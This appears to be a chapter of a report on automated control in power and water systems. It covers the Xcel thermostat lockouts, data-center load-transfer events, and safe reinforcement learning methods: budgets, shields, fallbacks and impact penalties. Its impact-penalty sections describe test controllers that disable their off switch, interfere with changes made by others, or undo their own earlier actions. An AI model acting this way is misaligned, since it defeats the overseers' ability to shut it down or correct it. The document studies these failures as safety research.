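On August 30, 2022, with temperatures around 90°F, Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours. They had joined a program that let the company adjust their air conditioning on hot days, in return for $100 at sign-up and $25 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that customers could normally override these adjustments, but not during an "energy emergency". Boston 25 News reported that this was the first such lockout in the program's six years.

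In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one customer said his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F. Others wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88°F. These customer-reported temperatures don't show whether the program set some thermostats too high or some air conditioners couldn't keep up. Xcel replied that the program was voluntary.

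That defense is fair for the inconvenience, which people had accepted money for, but weaker for the health risk. The person who signed up may not be the person most at risk from heat, and after six summers without a lockout, members had little reason to think about one. The rule also removed the override when people were most likely to need it. The 22,000 members were less than 2% of Xcel's 1.3 million electric customers in the state, so a small group provided this relief for everybody else.

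Keeping an emergency override would probably have reduced the power savings only a little. Suppose the lock saves 1 kW in each home, or 22 MW in total. If one household in ten overrides it, the utility loses 2.2 MW of those savings. Xcel could reduce the loss further by allowing overrides only in homes that get hotter than a set temperature, such as 82°F. The lock was a fixed rule in the program's terms and did not involve machine learning.

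### Northern Virginia, July 2024 and after

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment at each end of the line then reconnected it three times, as engineers had set it to do, in case the fault had cleared. The fault hadn't cleared, and NERC's *Incident Review* counts six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

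Data centers have batteries to cover gaps this short, but many also have a control that moves the whole site to backup power if it counts three voltage dips within a minute. The site then stays off the grid until a person reconnects it. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. In total, demand in the area fell by about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centers.

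Each setting was reasonable by itself. Reconnecting a line quickly is useful because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear within a moment. Switching to backup power after three dips is a sensible precaution for a data center in case a longer failure follows. The problem came from combining the two settings in an area with so many data centers. NERC found that the operators had not anticipated the loss, since they traditionally plan for losing large power plants, not large customers. When a lot of demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise, and they can damage equipment or cause further disconnections if they rise far enough.

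That didn't happen in 2024, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. A similar event of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled loose on another line in the area. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion that the apparent cause was badly tightened bolts. Data centers using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect about a minute later. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4%.

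This feedback is somewhat like the one in Texas, where cutting demand also cut supply. In Virginia, each data center that disconnected made the voltage worse for those still on the grid. For a single site, the controls worked very well because the computers kept running, but the controls had no instruction to account for the grid's other customers.

The accounts of these events don't describe households losing power. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30, and the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour. In August 2026, PJM said the grid had had no significant reliability impacts. By November, PJM (2026) was asking federal regulators to approve new rules and calling the transfers serious threats to reliability and safety. Both descriptions can be right, because the damage so far has been small but the events have grown to two and a half times their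 earlier size. The grid operators' findings don't cover the exhaust from the backup generators.

The Texas grid has had similar trouble. In slides published by NERC (2026), an ERCOT engineer lists events since 2023 in which large customers dropped off after a fault. Some of these events involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors, so the problem isn't unique to data centers. According to a draft alert from NERC (2026), planning studies had failed to predict the losses of computing load in the Texas and eastern grids.

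NERC published the final version of that alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), in May, 11 weeks before the July event. NERC asks grid companies to take seven actions, including collecting data centers' protection settings and modeling how they respond to faults. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, it was only NERC's third alert at this level. Companies must report what they have done but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

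PJM officials then moved toward binding rules. In September, one official told a planning meeting that this type of operation was "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). On November 16, PJM filed a proposal that would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through ordinary faults. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC also sent a proposal to federal regulators that month.

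AI comes into this story only as a user of electricity. NERC gives AI training as one example of the computing done at these sites. The control that counted to three in 2024 was a fixed rule that a few lines of code could reproduce.

### How much of this record concerns AI?

Sorting the cases by source of harm gives a mixed picture, with no single kind of mistake behind them.

| Case | What made the decision | Source of harm |
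|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | Human orders and critical-load lists | Need left out (power for gas sites), and burden on a few |
| Brisbane, 2011 | Engineers following a manual | Disputed; if there was a fault, wrong input (how they used forecasts) |
| California, 2020 | Conventional optimization | Wrong input (demand scheduled too low) |
| Colorado, 2022 | Rule-based automation | Too little weight on comfort and health, and burden on a few |
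| Northern Virginia, 2024–2026 | Rule-based automation | Need left out (stability for other customers) |

"Left out" seems to describe Texas better than "wrong input". The case could count as a wrong input, since the critical-load lists had room for gas sites but lacked the entries. But most of the sites surveyed were missing, which suggests that the process for making the lists had overlooked the whole category.

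Machine learning did not make the harmful decision in any of these cases. One explanation is that people have rarely let it make such decisions. Four of the five cases date from 2022 or earlier, before the deployments that CAISO and ERCOT described in 2025 and 2026. Those newer tools mostly forecast or advise, and a person can catch a bad suggestion before it affects anyone. The five cases were also chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often any kind of software fails.

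The other explanation is that machine learning failures happen but aren't publicly recorded as such. This is plausible because investigators of blackouts look mainly for physical and procedural causes, such as frozen equipment or a missing list entry. The Texas inquiry recommended better short-term demand forecasts for extreme weather, and a bad forecast from a neural network would lead to the same recommendation as one from a spreadsheet. And if most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI system did, as the expert quoted by Wilden said, they can't reliably report its mistakes.

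The size of a harm also affects whether anyone investigates it. The flaw in California's market software came to light in an inquiry that followed two days of blackouts and a request from the governor. Software that left a hundred homes with weak water pressure at breakfast would not get that kind of attention.

The lack of deployment is probably a sufficient explanation for the years before about 2023. It is much less convincing for 2025 and 2026, because use has grown faster than incident-reporting requirements. If Santee Cooper's new weather model predicted a temperature one degree too high for a freezing morning, and the utility had to cut off some customers as a result, the official cause would most likely be the cold.

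## Can a learning controller be held to fixed limits?

Researchers are building learned controllers that could one day make decisions like the ones people made in Texas and Brisbane. A reinforcement-learning controller learns its rule for acting by trial and error, and nobody can look up that rule the way an ERCOT engineer can look up a penalty price. Engineers can still impose limits, either by building them into the training so that the controller learns to avoid the harm, or by adding software that blocks or replaces the trained controller's actions.

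### A budget for each harm

*Constrained reinforcement learning* puts the limit in the training. The controller maximizes its expected reward while the expected total of each harm stays at or below a budget:

maximize E[ Σ r(t) ]

subject to E[ Σ c(i, t) ] ≤ d(i), for every harm i

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, c(i, t) is the amount of harm i at that step, and d(i) is the budget for harm i. E is the average over random events, such as weather and breakdowns.

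*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) sets two such budgets for simulated tasks designed with grid operators. The first allows no load shedding and no parts of the grid splitting off. The second allows a limited number of line overloads. It counts each overloaded line once per step, so a line at 101% of its limit counts the same as one at 150%.

At the start of training, nobody knows which actions will cause harm, so the controller can't simply obey the budget. The usual method puts a price on each harm and adjusts it as training goes on:

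1. Run the controller in a simulator and record the reward and the harm.
2. Compare the average harm with the budget.
3. Raise the price if the harm is over budget and lower it if the harm is under, but never below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average harm − d)).
4. Adjust the controller so that it earns more of the reward minus λ times the harm.
5. Repeat until the harm settles at or below the budget.

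The number η sets how fast the price moves. Suppose the budget is one outage hour a year, the price starts at $1,000 per hour, and η is $100. If the controller averages five outage hours a year, the price rises to $1,400. If the next version averages three, the price rises to $1,600. If the version after that averages half an hour, the price falls to $1,550.

This approach has an advantage over the penalty prices in dispatch software because an engineer chooses a number of outage hours, which people can discuss, and training finds the dollar figure. But this is still a soft constraint. The finished controller treats an outage hour as costing about $1,550 and will accept one if the reward is large enough.

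The method can also fail without anyone noticing. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces hard limits on voltage and line flow with a safety cost, because a pass or fail result doesn't show how a learning controller could improve. The formula penalizes the controller only when the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, but according to the paper's settings, the network that predicts this cost can only produce values between 0 and 1. If both are taken literally, the penalty is always zero, and any improvement in safety must come from other parts of the method.

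### What an average hides

A controller that must average no more than one outage hour a year can cut a town's power for one hour every year or for ten hours once a decade. For someone who relies on a home oxygen machine, the ten-hour outage could outlast the battery. Training may even favor the longer, rarer outage if running the grid close to its limits earns a little more reward in the other nine years.

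Many training methods also discount later harms. With a discount of 1% per five-minute step, an outage a day away counts less than 6% as much as an outage now.

In theory, a budget of zero rules out harm entirely, because harm can't be negative and so averages zero only if it never happens. But the penalty in step 3 then keeps rising as long as any run contains a violation, and the controller may learn very little. Marchesini and colleagues tested a standard algorithm with adjustable penalties on a grid of 14 substations, the smallest in their set. It failed to control the grid and often exceeded its budgets. Its overloads were worse than those of controllers trained without constraints, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of learning under the constraints.

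Another remedy is to limit the worst cases instead of the average. *Conditional value at risk* is the average harm in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth of years. For the controller with one bad year in ten, that average is ten hours, so a two-hour limit would rule it out but allow the controller with one outage hour every year.

Limiting the worst outcomes requires much more knowledge of the physical system. The simulator must accurately represent how often rare events happen and how equipment behaves in them. If engineers simulate 1,000 years and set a limit on the worst 1%, only ten simulated years determine whether the controller meets it. If none of those ten includes frozen gas wells, the controller can meet the limit and still be unprepared for a winter like the one Texas had in 2021.

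### Filters and fallbacks

A safety filter, or shield, sits between the controller and the equipment. It predicts the result of each proposed action and substitutes the nearest safe action if the proposed one would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) defines the nearest action as the one that changes the fewest proposed control settings. For example, if the controller proposes to open two lines and that would overload a third, the filter might open only one. This count treats all switches as equal, so the substitute may still affect customers very differently from the proposed action.

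Malik tested the idea on a simulated 14-substation grid in which a line had failed. Each run could last up to 200 five-minute steps, or almost 17 hours.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | 50 | 121% of limit | 0 |
| Learned, with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller, with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

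The filter tripled the first controller's survival, but lines still reached 114% of their limit on average, even though the filter's threshold was 98%. The paper's appendix suggests this happened because the filter in the experiments replaced a blocked action with doing nothing, rather than searching for the nearest safe action, and doing nothing leaves an overloaded line overloaded. On a larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps with or without the filter. Adding the filter to the two-level controller still lowered its average peak loading from 98% to 87%, though a simpler learned controller reached 88% without a filter.

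A filter needs an accurate model of the grid that runs fast enough to check an action before it takes effect. Malik's filter checks only one step ahead, so it could approve an action that is safe for five minutes but leaves no safe choice half an hour later. Malik suggests checking several steps ahead as future work.

A fallback requires less knowledge of physics. Software monitors the system for trouble and hands control to a conventional controller or a person. This requires working sensors, a backup that can handle the conditions at handover, and enough time. If a town uses 60 cubic meters of water an hour and the backup takes an hour to start the pump, it has to take over while the tank still holds at least 160 cubic meters to keep it from falling below 100. A late handover is harder to correct at a reservoir, because no backup can quickly empty flood space that a learned controller has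 already filled.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to take manual control of a malfunctioning tool among the conditions for control-room staff to accept it. The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019, have tested whether software can call for human help. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the 2021 contest gave software credit for warning a human operator in good time before the grid failed, and more credit for naming the right area. The rules also limited how often the software could raise the alarm, since an operator who gets constant warnings will start to ignore them.

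### Cooling data centers and commercial buildings

The main deployed case began at Google's data centers. The company's AI cooling system had been applying its own settings for some months when *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described its eight safety mechanisms. The system discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently. It checks the rest against the operators' list of limits, and the data center's local control system then checks them against its own limits. Software monitors the plant for violations and keeps the cloud and the site in constant contact. If the system breaks a limit, control shifts automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules remain as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

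Gamble and Gao reported that the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. This is Google's own comparison with its past performance, so the savings could partly reflect other changes at the sites. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better test. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used a learned controller to run the cooling at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, it alternated days with Trane's conventional controller, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13%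 less at the complex. The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was near its capacity and the controller had fewer options.

Every five minutes, the software generated up to about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The software discarded any combination predicted to break a limit, with a safety margin that grew when the networks' predictions differed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried one with a less certain prediction to learn from the result.

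The final 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings came from long discussions with Trane and the facility managers. Managers could easily tell when something was wrong in a given situation, but they couldn't list every rule in advance and had never needed to. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get numerical penalties for breaking a limit, which is one reason the software screens out actions it predicts will break one instead of penalizing them.

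The first lists were too strict. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so the conventional controller took over. The engineers also noticed that the conventional controller used settings forbidden to the learned one, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. That seems reasonable, but it carries a risk because a limit that protects against a rare danger looks the same as an overcautious one until something goes wrong.

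The training data caused a less obvious problem because the conventional controller had used many of the same settings all year. The networks learned to predict its results well while ignoring the settings. Such a network would predict the same temperature whatever the controller did, making it useless for checking limits. The team wrote tests to catch this and trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional one.

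Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45°F. But the limit applied to the sensor reading rather than the water's actual temperature. If the shared sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm while the records showed that the limit had been met.

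These results are now several years old, and the work that followed looks modest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the commercial work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centers as confirmed reinforcement learning, because their system may be closer to predictive control, which forecasts the results of actions and picks the best. The distinction is unclear, since Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) adds a few other deployments, including cooling at sites of the telecommunications company TELUS and a 15,000-square-meter commercial building in Northern Europe. It also cites a real-world case in which the controller was trained with an adjustable penalty for harm.

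### Learned control of simulated power grids

Learned grid control has a longer record in simulators. In RTE's contests, software keeps a simulated grid running by switching lines or rearranging connections inside substations, and in later contests also by changing power plants' output. A run ends as soon as any customer or generator is disconnected. That rule is stricter than real grid operation, but van der Sar and colleagues point out that the contests don't require the grid to be ready for the failure of any single component, which real operators do require.

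*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the 2020 contest, which had two tracks of 24 week-long scenarios. A program that never acted would score 0, and one that kept the grid running to the end would score 80. A team from Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. On the track where an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, there were nine scenarios that every entrant failed, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was highest. On the other track, which varied the share of renewable power, there were seven.

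The ten best entries on each track all simulated their actions before taking them, including every entry that used reinforcement learning. The organizers concluded that the teams didn't fully trust the learned decisions alone. The runner-up on the renewables track scored 49 without reinforcement learning, by simulating about 200 preselected actions. A learned program won the 2022 contest, but the second- and third-place programs again used no learning.

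Marchesini and colleagues' benchmark shows more clearly how performance falls as grids grow. The table shows the average share of a month that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, kept each grid running. In one version, a rule makes the controller do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. In the other, a rule returns the grid to its original layout when conditions are safe.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the "do nothing" rule | With the "return to normal" rule |
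|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with random line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The best score on a larger grid, 0.29, equals about nine days out of a month. Simple rules helped a lot, but far from enough. The researchers limited each training run to 48 hours on ordinary processors, so more computing power might produce better scores.

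In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported progress using a language model during training to suggest replacements for the controller's poor actions. A simulator calculated what each replacement would do. On a 118-substation grid, the resulting controller kept the grid running for about 30 hours on average, compared with 8 for a standard learning algorithm. At least one line was overloaded 0.42% of the time, down from 1.03%, and at least one voltage was out of range 1.7% of the time, down from 4.3%. On a real grid, 0.42% would still be about 37 hours a year. The language model was open and had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

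The results on 36 substations show that violation rates can mislead on their own. A controller guided by simple physics had the lowest overload rate, 0.45%, but kept the grid running for the shortest time. The rate covers only the period before the grid fails, so a controller can have few violations and still cause an early blackout. Adding the safety training to an earlier method kept the grid running longer but raised the overload rate from 1.38% to 1.50%.

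### When the model is wrong or the list is incomplete

Luo and colleagues separate limits on settings from limits on readings. Software can guarantee only the limits on settings. For example, it can avoid ever setting a chiller above 52°F by checking each command before sending it. Whether the temperature in the pipe is within its limit 15 minutes later depends on the weather, the equipment and the accuracy of the software's prediction.

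Malik describes the filter's protection as independent of how well the controller has learned. That is fair, but the protection still depends on the simulator. If the simulator sets a line's limit at 100 MW and a heat wave has reduced the real limit to 85 MW, the filter will allow a flow of 95 MW. Budgets on average or worst-case harm require even more of the simulator, which has to represent years of weather and breakdowns correctly. A fallback depends least on a model of the grid, but a faulty sensor can stop it from taking over.

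Even a perfect model wouldn't protect a need that nobody listed. Luo and colleagues' controller saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could do less work. This can make the towers noisier and increase evaporation, and one of the sites included apartments. If nobody has listed nighttime noise, a training budget doesn't include it, a filter allows the louder setting, and a fallback doesn't take over. A facility manager would recognize the problem as soon as a resident complained. Researchers have also proposed penalizing large changes of any kind, which would make a controller somewhat more cautious before anyone complains.

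## How do impact penalties work, and how have they done in tests?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested penalizing change to the environment in general, to cover harms that nobody has listed. Their example is a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who foresees that accident can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. A penalty on all change would lead the robot to favor ways of moving the box that disturb the room less.

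Amodei and colleagues expected most side effects to be bad because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want. A random change is therefore more likely to make things worse than better. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it is weaker for people whom the present arrangement serves badly, such as residents of the hundred homes on the hill under the first pumping schedule.

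### Baseline, deviation and strength

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form of an impact penalty as:

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline state it is compared with. d measures the deviation between the two, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a soft constraint, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. This is deliberate, because some tasks can't be done without some impact, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

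The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose a water tank holds 100 cubic meters when the controller starts. The town uses 10 cubic meters an hour, and the controller pumps in 4. Deviation is the difference between the tank's level and its level under the baseline.

| Baseline | Level used for comparison in hours 1, 2 and 3 | Penalty for pumping | Penalty for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
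| Starting state | 100, 100, 100 | 6, 12, 18 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Inaction since the start | 90, 80, 70 | 4, 8, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stepwise inaction (skipping only the latest action) | 90, 84, 78 | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the controller is penalized for the water the town uses. It could reduce the penalty to zero by shutting the valve to the town. Researchers call this *interference*, and Amodei and colleagues had already warned that such a controller would resist every source of change, including other people.

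Comparing with inaction since the start removes that incentive, but the controller is still penalized for water it pumped hours ago. After it receives its reward for filling the tank, it can reduce later penalties by draining the extra water, which is called *offsetting*. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) to prevent offsetting. The baseline penalizes each change only once, when the controller makes it, so undoing the change doesn't reduce later penalties.

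The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If a controller puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it falls off and breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is to compare two simulations of doing nothing for a while, one that starts with the action and one that doesn't. Both inaction baselines also work only if doing nothing is a sensible default, which it isn't for a robot holding a heavy box.

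### Measuring what remains possible

A difference in water level is easy to measure, but no single number describes a whole building or city, so the measured difference depends on how engineers represent it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as constant or as always changing. They also considered penalizing a controller's influence over its surroundings, using a standard measure from information theory. But under that measure, a button that can cut power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence, the same as a button that does almost nothing.

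Later methods measure what a controller could still do after an action. *Relative reachability* starts with how easily it could get from state x to state y:

R(x, y) = γ^N

N is the number of steps on the fastest route, and γ is a number slightly below 1. (If chance affects the route, R is an average.) The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all possible states y:

d(s, b) = average of max(0, R(b, y) − R(s, y))

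With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. If an action moves it to four steps away, its reachability falls to about 0.66, a loss of 0.15. If the action makes it unreachable, the loss is the full 0.81. An older measure depended only on whether the controller could return to the baseline state, so any irreversible action brought the maximum penalty. After breaking one vase, a controller could break 99 more without increasing the penalty. With relative reachability, the penalty grows with each additional broken vase because each one makes more states unreachable.

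*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of n auxiliary goals, and the controller learns how much reward it could still earn on each. It then pays for the average change:

adjusted reward = r(a) − (λ / n) · Σ |Q(i, a) − Q(i, nothing)|

Q(i, a) is the most reward the controller can still get on goal i if it takes action a now, and λ is the penalty strength. The goals don't have to describe what people care about. The hope is that an action that ruins something valuable also changes how much reward the controller can get on many unrelated goals.

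Suppose a controller draws water from a well and has two auxiliary goals, keeping groundwater high and keeping the pump in good condition.

| Action | Task reward | Groundwater value | Pump value | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Pump slowly | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Pump fast | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Fast pumping scores 10 − 3.5λ and slow pumping scores 7 − 0.5λ. Both score 6.5 when λ is 1. The controller switches to slow pumping when λ is above 1 and stops pumping when λ is above 14. The useful range for λ is therefore between 1 and 14, but an engineer who doesn't know which harms to expect has no direct way to find it.

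The same λ can also have different effects in different versions of the method. The 2019 version divides the total change by the total value under inaction (14 in this example) instead of by the number of goals, so the controller would switch to slow pumping at a λ of 7.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes improvements too. If an action refilled the well and raised the groundwater value from 8 to 12, the controller would receive a penalty of 2. The method counts gains because a controller about to be shut down could improve its prospects on nearly every goal by disabling its off switch, and a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also get in the way of desirable change.

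### Tests in small grid worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in simulated worlds of a few dozen squares. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a controller walks to a goal in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, controllers using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0 out of 1. A controller with no penalty scored 0.8, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, both methods did well in this test and in two others, which involved a box and a vase.

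Turner and colleagues ran five tests, changing one design choice at a time. The controller had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing its own rescue of a vase, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Controller | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | 5 | None |
| The same, with starting-state baseline | 3 | Off switch, pallet |
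| The same, with inaction baseline | 4 | Vase |
| The same, penalizing losses only | 4 | Off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off switch |

These tests used 30 random auxiliary goals, and in the crate test five were enough. This is the most encouraging result from the small worlds, because it suggests designers can protect something without naming it. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains. Together with the restaurant results, this expectation suggests that the baseline matters more than the choice between these two measures.

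Both sets of tests gave the penalties unusually good conditions. The version that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, while a version that learned without a model disabled its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each test, using a score of true performance that was hidden from the controller. A real-world designer wouldn't have that score, because it already includes the harm that the penalty is supposed to catch.

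### Future tasks and delayed harm

Why should a loss of options count as harm at all? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want to use the same place for something else later. A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it. Their method replaces the penalty with a bonus for staying able to complete unknown future tasks, each of which is to reach some particular state:

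bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^max(N(i), N′(i))

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N(i) is the number of steps the controller would need to complete it from the current state. N′(i) is the number an imaginary copy of the controller would need if it had followed the baseline, such as doing nothing, from the start. D is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before then. This simplified version of the formula leaves out chance.

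The controller gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been by default, because the formula takes the larger of N and N′. When the researchers first tried the bonus without a baseline, the controller took the customer's sushi because it might be useful for a later task. It left the sushi alone once they added the baseline.

If the copy needs two steps and the controller needs four, the bonus for that task falls from 0.81 to 0.66 when γ is 0.9. Relative reachability gives the same loss of 0.15, and the paper shows that the two methods create the same incentives in a world without randomness. Its main contribution is a justification for the formula, along with a proof that the bonus doesn't reward interference in such a world. The proof doesn't extend to worlds with randomness.

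The paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. Suppose a controller has to leave a house to reach a store, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The controller is penalized for the coming damage when it opens the door. After that, the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the door, because the vase would break anyway if it did nothing. Comparing with inaction since the start does give it a reason, because the door would never have been opened and the vase would be intact.

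This brings back the problem of offsetting, because closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to distinguish the two, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. That is sensible, but it means the designer must also get this part of the task reward right.

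In tests, an exact version of the method with a baseline avoided every side effect in four small games. It ran out of memory on a fifth game, which had three boxes to move and three coins to collect. With a neural network estimating the bonus, the method could run on the fifth game and caused about one side effect per game, compared with three without the bonus.

### SafeLife, 2020

SafeLife tested whether impact penalties could work in a much larger world. It is a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. A level has billions of possible states, and disturbing one pattern can start a chain of changes.

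In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained controllers to create gray cells in marked areas in three tasks and to remove red cells in a fourth. The levels also contained green patterns, which didn't affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far these patterns ended up from where they would have been without the controller. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 points.

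The researchers compared five controllers:

- Two used standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, with no penalty.
- One paid for every cell that differed from the starting state.
- Two used attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal.

In the main version of attainable utility preservation, the controller moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number. That number, which nobody had given a meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The controller spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this controller with PPO, which had no penalty.

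| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on the second and fourth tasks, but it also earned less reward. On the third task, where the world kept changing by itself, it usually earned no reward. Comparing with the starting state also failed in the restaurant test, where the world changed by itself too.

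These results were impressive for a goal with no intended meaning, but uneven. The researchers had tuned their settings on the easy levels, where the reduction was largest. In separate runs on other easy levels, the same settings produced just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%. The main comparison also tested controllers on the levels they had trained on. When every game used a new level, side effects tended to rise but stayed below PPO's.

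More auxiliary goals had helped in the small worlds, but here four or eight goals worked worse than one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. At high values of λ, the controller stopped moving entirely. The work is six years old and used small networks, so it is weak evidence of how well a current system would do.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

All of these methods require someone to choose the penalty strength in advance. In their future-task tests, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value that still let the controller do its job. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a strict penalty and lowering it until the controller became useful. Either way, the chosen value can become wrong when conditions change.

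Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May, let the strength vary during use. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of harm, α, instead of λ. At each step, the software picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Σ |q(i, a) − q(i, safe action)|

U is the score for the main task. Each q is an overseer's score, which could come from an auxiliary goal, a simple rule or a smaller AI model. After each action, the software observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and adjusts the penalty strength:

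λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Suppose α is 5% and η, the step size, is 0.1. A harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action on λ, which keeps the rate of harm near one in 20. λ resembles the penalty weight that constrained training puts on each harm, except that λ keeps adjusting after training ends.

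Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions, whatever conditions the controller meets,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀) / η + 1) / T

λ* is a strength at which the software always chooses the safe action, and λ₀ is the strength at the start. If λ* is 2 and λ₀ is 0, the bound is 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. The early protection is weak, but an operator can improve it by starting with a strict penalty. With λ₀ at 2, the bound after 100 actions is 6%.

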